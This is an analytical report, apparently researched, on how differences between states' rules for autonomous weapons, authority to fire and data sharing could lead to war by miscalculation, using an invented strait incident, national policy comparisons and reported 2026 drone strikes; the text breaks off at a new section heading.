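# How differing national rules on autonomous weapons, authority to fire and data sharing could lead to war by miscalculation

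## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The idea predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met that definition since the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

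States write their own rules on how much an autonomous weapon may do alone, who may order it to fire, and what they tell allies and rivals. Some analysts fear that, in a crisis, differences between these rules could lead one side to misread what the other side's weapon has done and respond with force. They fear that a small incident could then grow into a catastrophic war, though no known war has started this way.

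### An incident in a disputed strait

In an invented case that illustrates the fear, two states, A and B, claim the same strait. One night, an armed, uncrewed patrol boat belonging to A is patrolling there when a crewed boat from B turns towards it at speed to avoid a fishing vessel that the patrol boat's sensors have missed. The patrol boat's software classifies the approach as an attack, and the boat opens fire, killing sailors on B's boat. One of A's operators, watching a screen on shore, can stop the firing but acts too late.

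None of this broke A's rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and how it may use force. A's orders let the boat fire in self-defence while a person watches and can stop an attack the machine has begun, an arrangement usually called a human on the loop. B's orders require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack, and in B's navy that person must be an officer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) credits this way of classifying weapons to the campaign group Human Rights Watch and identifies reaction time as its weakness. The Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles, can run automatically because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship, and at that speed a person on the loop can do little.

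Release authority is the power to order or permit fire, together with the rules on who holds it. On B's boat, an officer holds it. In A's navy, an admiral gave it to the machine months before the boat sailed. This is pre-delegation, which means handing release authority to a lower commander or a machine before the situation arises. This arrangement is realistic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) waives its senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets", although a boat with a crew aboard would be hard to describe that way.

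B's naval staff have never seen A's rules and assume they are similar to B's, under which weapons fire only on an officer's order. They conclude that someone in A's chain of command chose to kill B's sailors, and on their advice B's leaders order a strike on A's nearest frigate. That order is a miscalculation, meaning a decision to use force based on a false belief about what the other side did, intends or will do.

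A's leaders had ordered nothing. They learn of the patrol boat's shots at about the same time as the strike on the frigate, which they take as the opening of a war. B's leaders had meant the strike as a measured response. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, uses the standard term "inadvertent escalation" for a deliberate act that the other side finds more threatening than intended. In accidental escalation, nobody in authority intended the act that makes the conflict worse. The patrol boat's shots count as accidental because A's admirals did not intend to fire on these sailors, though the term fits a little awkwardly since they did intend the rule.

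Inadvertent escalation happens even without autonomous weapons. In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, define escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and one side may not see the other's. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the missiles' first use as a major escalation.

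In the strait, A's ally C has a patrol aircraft overhead. Its camera has recorded the fishing vessel, and the recording would explain B's sudden turn. Data sharing means passing sensor, targeting, warning or incident information to allies or rivals. C's data-sharing rules forbid the crew to send video to A without clearance from their capital, and nobody has arranged a way to send it to B. The aircraft is also in some danger, because A has just changed its codes for identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio signals by which a military recognises its own and allied aircraft, and C's crew still have the old ones. Another of A's patrol boats is now tracking the aircraft as hostile.

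A hotline between the two naval headquarters, or a public notice from A on how its boats respond when another vessel approaches, might have given B's staff time to ask a question. Both are confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce misreading between rivals. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas describes them as flexible tools that can include information exchange, verification and limits on military activity. A common baseline requires more of states. It is a minimum rule that several of them adopt, whatever stricter rules each keeps for itself. For example, A and B could agree that no weapon in the strait fires in peacetime without a person's order, and B could still require that person to be an officer.

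### The claim as a chain

Without the boats, the claim has five links:

1. The two sides' rules differ.
2. At least one side does not know of the difference, or misjudges it.
3. That side misreads something the other side's forces do.
4. Its reply comes before leaders can talk.
5. The conflict grows into a catastrophic war.

War follows by this route only if all five links hold, so its probability is the product of each link's probability given the ones before it, and cannot exceed the smallest of these. As an illustration, if each link held half the time once the earlier ones had, war would follow in about three cases out of a hundred. Differing rules could therefore lead one state to misread another without war following. Nobody has real figures for these probabilities. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue, writes that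 no widely accepted method exists for estimating how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is.

People already misjudge real rules on autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and various world leaders often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. If people inside the Pentagon get their own published rule wrong, it is understandable that B's staff misjudged rules they had never read. Examining the hardware more closely would not have helped them much either. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. As Just Security observes, whether such a weapon is autonomous depends on policy as well as engineering, and a rival cannot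 see the policy by looking at the weapon. Differences in terminology also cause misunderstanding. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* grew out of the same US-Chinese dialogue, whose two teams decided that they needed parallel glossaries to be sure what the other meant.

The closest published statement of the misreading is in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It raises the question B's staff faced: if an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, is that a signal from the other side's political leaders or an accident? The paper acknowledges that the problem is old, because governments have never been sure that a rival's captains were doing what their capital wanted. According to the paper, autonomy adds a further doubt about whether anyone intended the act at all.

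That doubt can also help prevent a war. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery shooting down a Turkish jet, after which Moscow blames the targeting software. Washington, which does not want to go to war on Turkey's behalf, can use the claim as a way out, whether or not it is true: "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Leys adds that leaders might still hold the weapon's owner responsible. B's staff in the strait never faced that choice, because they did not know that a machine could have fired without an order.

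Speed matters to the fourth link. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that unintended engagements, and the unpredictable escalation that follows them, leave less time for diplomacy. Sisson divides a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response, and sees a particular danger in the response because an injured state that also answers with AI-enabled weapons creates another chance for a failure or a provocation, which can start the cycle again.

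Most incidents between armed forces stop well short of war, so the last step in the claim, from incident to war, needs the most support. "Catastrophic" here means a war between major powers, possibly nuclear. It does not include the loss of a frigate or a week of skirmishing that ends in a truce. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) studies the most feared version, in which a conventional crisis between nuclear-armed adversaries escalates although neither side intended it to.

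Two imagined scenarios suggest how the conflict might grow. In Leys's scenario, the United States and China agree a ceasefire after fighting in the South China Sea, but an American autonomous submersible that is out of contact, and so unaware of the truce, sinks a Chinese cruiser. China breaks off the talks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes leaders who program ever stricter defence policies into their border drones to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses the other side's next boundary, and leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult in practice and look weak for trying. This second scenario can lead to the same war without the middle step of the chain, because nobody needs to misread anything.

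Some analysts expect automated and autonomous weapons to reduce tension because they put fewer personnel at risk. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, records this view but argues that such weapons make unintended escalation more likely. Leys argues that clashes between machines put less pressure on leaders to retaliate, because destroyed drones leave no grieving families, but that leaders may send more patrols for the same reason. The result could be more crises over disputed territory, each of them less dangerous.

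### Three possible causes

If the war in the strait happened, an inquiry into its cause would find obvious explanations in both A's permissive rule and B's strict and ill-informed staff. It would help to change one thing at a time and consider whether the war would still have happened.

Suppose B's staff know exactly how A's patrol boats work, but both sets of rules stay the same. The sailors still die, but B's staff now know that shots do not necessarily mean an order was given, and they may telephone before they strike. If that is enough to prevent the war, ignorance caused it, and the remedy is information through published rules, agreed definitions and a hotline, without either navy having to change how it fights.

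Now suppose that B's staff know all this and war still breaks out. B's crews need an officer's approval to fire, while A's boats can fire without approval. B's commanders therefore expect to lose any sudden encounter, so they decide to sink A's patrol boats at the first sign of trouble. In this case the difference between the rules causes the war, and more information might even increase the danger. The remedy is to bring the rules closer together, which is the purpose of a common baseline.

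In the final case, both states follow A's rule and have published it. The rules are now the same and both states know them, but two uncrewed boats can still meet in the dark, each with software that classes the other's turn as an attack. The rule here is dangerous whatever the other side does, so A should change it, alone if necessary. Adopting A's rule as the common baseline for every navy in the region would make things worse, so advice to harmonise the rules is incomplete unless it specifies which rule to use.

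Sacks uses a thought experiment to separate some of these problems. A state blockades an area of sea with autonomous weapons programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance, and a rival approaches with crewed ships. Sacks asks whether the weapons reliably do what their owner expects, and whether the owner has conveyed this to the rival. If the weapons are reliable but the rival does not know it, the rival must decide with incomplete information, and the problem is almost purely one of ignorance. If they are unreliable but the rival believes the warning, the owner is bluffing with weapons it cannot predict, and better communication will not make them reliable. Sacks rates the blockade most stable when the weapons are reliable and both sides know it, even though one side's weapons fire automatically and the other side's ships carry crews. If that is right, a difference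 in how two forces operate does not by itself make an encounter unstable. However, the blockade is only an exercise in deterrence theory, and it assumes that the rival wants to avoid the red line and can tell where it is.

### Rivals and allies

A and B are rivals with conflicting rules. Each side acts on its own rule, and harm comes from how the other side interprets the act. The rules of A and C, who are allies, are incompatible in a different way. The video cannot reach the people who need it, and A's second boat cannot identify friendly forces, even though nobody in C's aircraft suspects A of hostile intent.

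In February 2026 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States tested roughly thirty autonomous capabilities together on Australia's east coast, and in earlier exercises the three navies had controlled one another's uncrewed craft. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) argues that national rules have not kept up with this joint use. In a combined formation, one ally's system might attack a contact while another's holds fire. An ally's system could also commit the United States to an escalation that Washington never decided on, before the allies had time to consult. The article is an opinion piece and cites no case in which this has happened. Its mechanism is still plausible, and it shows how differences among allies could lead to conflict with a rival, since a rival under fire from one ally's drone may not care whose rules applied.

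The distinction affects what states can safely disclose. Allies can show one another fairly detailed rules. But a rival who knows exactly what triggers a response from a patrol boat also knows how close its own ships can sail without consequence. Global Security Review predicts that adversaries will probe for this information by provoking an alliance's machines and watching which ones respond. A therefore has a reason to keep B partly ignorant, even though B's ignorance made the night in the strait so dangerous.

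### Why the evidence is indirect

In 2018, Leys acknowledged the lack of historical data on what autonomous weapons do in a crisis and reasoned from scenarios instead. The weapons have since reached the battlefield. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, in February 2025. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the V2U's record cannot show whether such a weapon would start a war.

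All the other evidence bears on some links of the chain and misses others. Policy documents can establish that rules differ, although militaries keep much of the detail in their rules of engagement secret. Theory, including formal models, can show that sensible leaders might misread each other, but not that they often do. In the historical crises, a person made nearly every decision to fire. Investigators of accidents with automatic air defences have worked out in detail how a machine and its crew came to fire on the wrong target, but most of these accidents happened in wars already under way. Wargames and computer simulations can run the whole chain from first shot to nuclear exchange, but their players know that nobody will die. The US-Soviet agreements on incidents at sea have a long record, but they applied to captains who could use their judgment.

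Even a real incident in a strait might provide little evidence of what caused it. In another part of Leys's South China Sea scenario, an American autonomous aircraft fires first on a Chinese autonomous air-defence system. The clash destroys both machines and the logs that would have explained why either acted. Each government accuses the other of starting it.

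## What national rules say about autonomous weapons

Governments have put many of their rules on autonomous weapons in writing, and these rules differ, starting with what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that international talks have not produced an agreed definition. Each government has therefore written its own or gone without one.

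The documents also differ in kind. The United States has a standing order to its own forces. Britain has a policy on military AI in general, Japan has guidelines for developing equipment that uses AI, and France relies on an opinion from its defence ethics committee. China and Russia have explained their positions mostly in non-binding papers for the United Nations talks in Geneva. Israel and India have published little beyond diplomatic statements and general principles. Ukraine has more combat experience with these weapons than almost any other country but has published no doctrine devoted to them. A diplomatic paper is weaker evidence of conduct than an order because it describes the rules a government would like others to accept, and the government's own officers may not have read it.

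| State and main text | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Human role | Who approves | Exempt or outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Once activated, selects and engages targets with no further operator action | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; no approval of each attack | Three senior officials before development, three before fielding | Semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence against equipment, some non-lethal weapons, mines, cyber tools |
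| China: papers for the UN talks (2018, 2022) | "Unacceptable" if lethal, free of human control throughout, unstoppable, indiscriminate and self-evolving | Human control, with power to suspend the weapon at any time | No office named | Weapons that lack any of the five traits |
| Russia: papers for the UN talks | Uncrewed system, other than ordnance, that works with no operator involvement | Human control, in whatever form each state chooses | No office named | Ordnance |
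| United Kingdom: defence AI policy (2022) and directive (2024) | No official definition | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Ministry of Defence, at a level that rises with risk | No list; limits set in advance can count as involvement |
| France: ethics committee opinion (2021) | Lethal system that can change its own rules of attack and act without command's assessment | Command sets the limits and keeps control | No single office named | "Partially autonomous" weapons, with safeguards |
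| Israel: statements at the UN talks | No binding definition | Appropriate human judgment | Military legal review | No list |
| India: UN statements and AI framework (2024) | No published definition | Human responsibility for the use of force | No office named for weapons | No list |
| Japan: equipment guidelines (2025) | Lethal weapon that works with no human involvement | Human involvement | Defence Ministry, after legal and technical review | Lighter review for low-risk AI |
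| Ukraine: no dedicated text | No published definition | Human responsibility, under principles agreed at the UN talks | No office named | No list |

Only the United States names the offices that must sign. Six of the nine (China, France, Japan, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom) are also parties to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether any new weapon would be unlawful. The protocol lets each state decide who checks, and states rarely publish the results.

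Britain's statements about autonomous weapons are hard to interpret without knowing its definitions. In 2017, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which no weapon then in service could do. Britain could therefore truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while its warships carried Phalanx guns that can fire automatically. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a workable definition, but the government declined. Its current phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", can mean a person supervising in real time or a person who set the weapon's limits before launch.

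Russia's definition of autonomous weapons excludes ordnance, a broad term for munitions. The V2U and similar attack drones destroy themselves when they hit a target, so Moscow could plausibly class them as ordnance and say they are not autonomous weapons.

### China's "unacceptable" weapon

In April 2018 China's diplomats backed a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A paper they submitted that month listed five traits of these weapons, and a 2022 paper used the same traits to describe an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it evolves, learning from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what people expected.

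The Chinese ban is usually read as covering only weapons that have all five listed traits, so each trait narrows it, though the wording leaves room to add more. On that reading, the ban covers very little that a military would plausibly build. To be banned, a weapon must be impossible to switch off, which few commanders would want, and must attack without distinguishing soldiers from civilians, which the law of war already forbids.

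The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous if people keep control of them, can suspend them at any time and use them lawfully. Some weapons are neither "acceptable" nor "unacceptable". For example, a drone that hunts for radars and cannot receive radio commands is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. If it also never learns anything new, it is not unacceptable either, because it does not evolve.

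Another hypothetical drone shows how differently two governments can judge the same weapon. It patrols a stretch of sea and attacks warships without human approval. It also retrains its recognition software on what its sensors record, so after a week it may attack kinds of warship its commanders never listed. An operator can recall it by satellite.

France would ban this drone. Its government has renounced lethal weapons that meet its ethics committee's definition, meaning they can change their own rules of attack beyond the limits set for them and act without any assessment by military command. China's list would not ban the drone, because an operator can recall it and it does not attack indiscriminately. A Chinese official might still reject it for lack of human control, but the papers do not define human control. The United States would permit it if the right officials approved. They might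 have to approve it repeatedly, because American rules call for a new review when a weapon's algorithms or intended targets change substantially.

An American officer who hears that China wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, and applies the American definition, will misread the term and expect Chinese forces to hold back weapons that Beijing considers acceptable. Two navies' drones may behave identically even if their definitions are incompatible, or very differently even if they share one. The disagreement over definitions is therefore better evidence for the second link, that states misjudge one another's rules, than for a difference in how their weapons behave.

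### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor" and that the department reissued the directive then because directives must be renewed every ten years, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only a target, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous only because their crews follow tactics that make it likely the missile will detect only the chosen target, so the same missile could change category if a crew fired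 it without following those tactics. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets.

Designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise enough judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, without approving any particular attack. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting.

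The Pentagon requires two approvals for most new autonomous weapons, one before formal development begins and one before forces receive the weapon. Its policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part in both. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or prompt the operator for instructions. For the second approval, they also check the test results, the operators' training, a legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service.

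Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though they still go through testing and legal checks. They include semi-autonomous weapons and devices that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against equipment such as incoming missiles are also exempt, provided that the attack is urgent or could overwhelm the defences. The exemption is looser for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vessels, the case closest to A's patrol boat. It does not require the attack to meet either condition, even though urgency is the usual argument for letting a gun fire by itself.

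When there is an urgent military need, any one of the four senior officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and has no provision for telling the public about it. It does not ban any particular weapon, as Horowitz told the same reporters, and it does not cover early scientific work.

These requirements do not include a human in the loop, but officials still say there is one. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. A foreign naval staff that believed this statement would misjudge American weapons in the same way that B's staff misjudged A's boat.

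### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how its forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV published its story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

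This is more a forecast than a permission. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the effects of their attacks, while Directive 3000.09 still governs the approval of new weapons. The doctrine is a little misleading in describing current practice as "human in the loop", because the directive already lets supervised weapons begin an attack by themselves.

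The Pentagon went further in its reply to Bloomberg, saying that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may be true of the software the department calls AI, but an automatic ship's gun selects and strikes targets and may not use AI. A rival's analyst would now have to reconcile three American accounts: the directive permits autonomous weapons after review, the doctrine predicts more of them, and the spokesman's statement suggests that there are none.

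On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires that people can monitor and correct AI systems, and that the new directive respect the chain of command. It does not specify whether the new directive should keep the senior review.

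The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive is known to have appeared by early December. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a detailed account of the department's autumn plans for an autonomous warfare command, does not mention one. The Pentagon may have signed it without announcing it, as happened with the targeting doctrine, and the memorandum separately called for a classified annex. The content of any update is therefore unknown, and the 2023 edition remains the latest that allies or rivals can openly read.

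Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised early concerns about haste in a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking what would protect American troops and allies if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited operators' judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The yearly review could also leave foreign military staffs unknowingly relying on outdated knowledge of the American rule, because the rule could change every year and some changes may stay unpublished. Under the old ten-year cycle, staffs that had studied the rule could rely on their knowledge for much longer.

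The administration has also tried to remove limits set by suppliers. Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, refused to drop contract terms that bar the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion. Under NSPM-11, no supplier may keep the ability to disable a military AI system or to alter it materially without the government's approval, so any remaining restraint will have to come from the military's own rules.

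### How closely practice follows the text

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined some of those rules in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The report covers what the Pentagon calls responsible AI, a set of principles and tasks meant to keep military AI safe and lawful. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with those principles and with the strategy for carrying them out. In April 2026, 29 of that strategy's 64 lines of work were still unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and a council meant to settle problems between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

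GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. Most teams had at least begun working towards following the principles. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may only mean that those teams were checking for risks as they should.

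The survey covered only ten of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. Some of those projects were at an early stage, and officials supplied the answers themselves. The principles come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction, the review's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ. The survey gives reason to doubt that a foreign government could predict how an American system will behave by reading American policy, since some of the people building these systems cannot say whether anyone will monitor them. It does not show that any American weapon has fired outside the rules.

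Software that only recommends targets can matter as much as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive's definition should cover software that selects targets and directs force, because people still apply the definition mainly to drones and munitions. In September 2026 three US senators asked for an investigation into two reported American failures. In one, a targeting platform relied on outdated map data in a strike at Minab in Iran. In the other, false information that may have come from an AI system led to an interdiction mission, which the military later aborted. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure. If the reports are right, a person could have approved every step, as a human-in-the-loop rule requires, and still acted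 on a machine's mistake.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine reportedly carried out autonomous attacks in 2026. The evidence is strongest for a Russian strike on 6 July in the city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians near a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Operators sent the drone towards the station. On the final stretch, software apparently trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target, but the drone hit a building on the way.

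Several kinds of evidence suggest that the drone was autonomous. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and the company confirmed that modules in photographs of the recovered drones were Nvidia's. The data on such modules was unencrypted, so investigators could read which classes of object the software was meant to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that, according to Ukrainian air defence officials, the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio traffic. The many news stories about the strike repeat a single investigation. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but code and hardware are harder to dismiss than testimony alone.

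The claims about Ukraine's own weapons are less well supported. A report on 10 June described ten "Terminator" drones that lost contact with their operators, found targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an obvious interest in the reputation of such drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until recently, was better placed to know. He told The New York Times, according to Tom's Hardware, that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against military equipment and fuel stores in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. No public evidence from wreckage or code supports either man's account.

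Experts could agree on every fact about the Zaporizhzhia drone and still disagree about whether it was autonomous. Under the American definition it probably was, because its software picked a target from a general class of objects. But one could argue that it was semi-autonomous, because an operator had already selected the petrol station and the software only guided the last seconds of flight. Under CSIS's stricter definition, a truly autonomous drone plans its own route, finds its target and chooses how to strike it. CSIS wrote in a paper, before news of the strike broke, that nobody had yet fielded such a drone. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the paper, later called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The two statements are compatible only because they use different meanings of autonomy.

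Ukraine has no published rule on autonomy in weapons, and Russia's papers leave the form of human control to each state. It would therefore be hard to show that either country broke such a rule by using such weapons, whether or not the deaths were lawful under the law of war. Both armies had a practical reason to make their drones more autonomous. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and a drone that loses the link to jamming usually falls or drifts off course, according to CSIS. Requiring a person to approve each attack makes the attack depend on that link too.

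### What the documents cannot show

Much of what a rival would need to know is secret, including most rules of engagement and the annex to NSPM-11. Militaries may withhold the results of a weapons review even when its criteria are public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review. Just Security interprets Directive 3000.09 to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly confirmed this.

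Software settings are harder still to observe, since a drone like Anduril's Altius looks the same whether or not it is set to wait for an operator's approval. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram autonomous weapons to correct faults, but the same feature would let a navy loosen its weapons' limits during a crisis. Settings also determine whether a drone that loses contact returns to base, circles until the link comes back or carries on with the attack, and the other side could learn which only by jamming it.

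Under pressure, people may act differently from what any written rule suggests. A deputy secretary might grant an urgent waiver the night before a fleet sails. A watch officer with half a minute to act might leave a supervised weapon in automatic mode because switching it off feels more dangerous, or might prevent it from firing even though the rules allow it. The directive requires both of them to use "appropriate care", but an adversary cannot predict from that phrase what either will do.

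## Who may order fire, and what militaries tell one another

A watch officer who opens fire uses authority delegated by someone more senior. In the US military, the secretary of defense approves standing rules of engagement, and commanders can add rules for a particular region or mission. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, a guide for military lawyers, summarises the unclassified part of the standing rules, which dated from 2005 and were still current when it was published.

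### How a conventional force passes authority down

American commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic to carry out their mission unless someone has restricted it. Some measures, however, first require approval from the president, the defense secretary or a regional commander.

No restriction on the mission removes a unit's right to defend itself. In the released text of the standing rules, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call this an obligation as well as a right, and extend it from actual attacks to "demonstrated hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. According to the handbook, officers at any level may judge that force is imminent, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate". They should try to calm the situation if time permits, but they don't have to, and their response may use more force than the act that provoked it. Two navies that both followed these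 rules could end up fighting, each defending itself against the other's self-defence. One purpose of the rules listed in the handbook is to keep American actions from forcing an opponent to respond in self-defence.

American and NATO air defenders also work under a weapons control status, which a commander can change by radio. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. An unidentified aircraft is fairly safe under weapons tight but can be fired on under weapons free, and its pilot cannot tell which status applies.

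Even a "weapons hold" order would not have stopped A's patrol boat from firing in the strait, because every weapons control status permits self-defence and the boat's software had misclassified B's turn as an attack. On a crewed ship, the captain judges whether each approaching boat means harm, but the people who set the thresholds in A's software had made that judgment months earlier for all boats.

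Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorise American forces to defend foreign ones. According to the handbook, coalition partners often understand self-defence differently. If American and coalition rules appear to conflict, American units keep following their own until the conflict is resolved.

### What a coalition commander cannot order

In the spring of 2006, rioters in the Afghan city of Meymana attacked a Norwegian contingent, which called for help. NATO's command could not send the nearest troops, most of them German, because their governments had forbidden them to leave their own areas. A British force eventually arrived. A senior American general called the episode "a near thing", according to Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on the alliance in Afghanistan.

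The Germans were under a national caveat, a limit that a government puts on its troops before lending them to a coalition. Some contingents could fight only defensively, and others could not operate at night or in snow. In Iraq, Japanese troops were not allowed to secure their own perimeter, so they relied on the Dutch. Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats*, drew on about 85 interviews with officers and officials and found that multiparty governments tended to impose more caveats. The least enthusiastic party can demand conditions before it agrees to send troops.

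NATO generals counted between 50 and 80 known national restrictions on the use of troops in Afghanistan, but nobody knows how many unwritten ones there were. Governments normally tell a coalition about their official caveats but are less open about the rest, which allies may discover only when a contingent refuses a request. This is good evidence for the second link of the chain, that states misjudge one another's rules, because it comes from the most closely integrated alliance in the world, whose members had strong reasons to tell one another. It is weaker evidence for the later links, because the restrictions usually kept troops where they were, which harms the people calling for help but seldom starts a war.

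Differences between allies have even helped prevent a confrontation with a rival. In June 1999, Russian troops seized the airport at Pristina in Kosovo, and NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused, telling Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Officers call this playing a red card. The senior officer of each contingent can veto a coalition order on behalf of the government at home. With a single chain of command, the British might have had to obey. An autonomous boat could carry some caveats in its software, such as a line it may not cross, but it could hardly have recognised, as Jackson did, that a lawful-sounding order was a terrible idea.

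A rival that managed to read the caveats could still be wrong about what troops would do. Roger Housen, a Belgian colonel who served in Kabul in 2003 and 2004, needed an escort into the dangerous Panjshir Valley. His minister refused to lift the caveat that kept Belgian troops near the airport and headquarters, but Housen took them anyway because Brussels would not find out unless somebody died.

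### Nuclear release and the always/never problem

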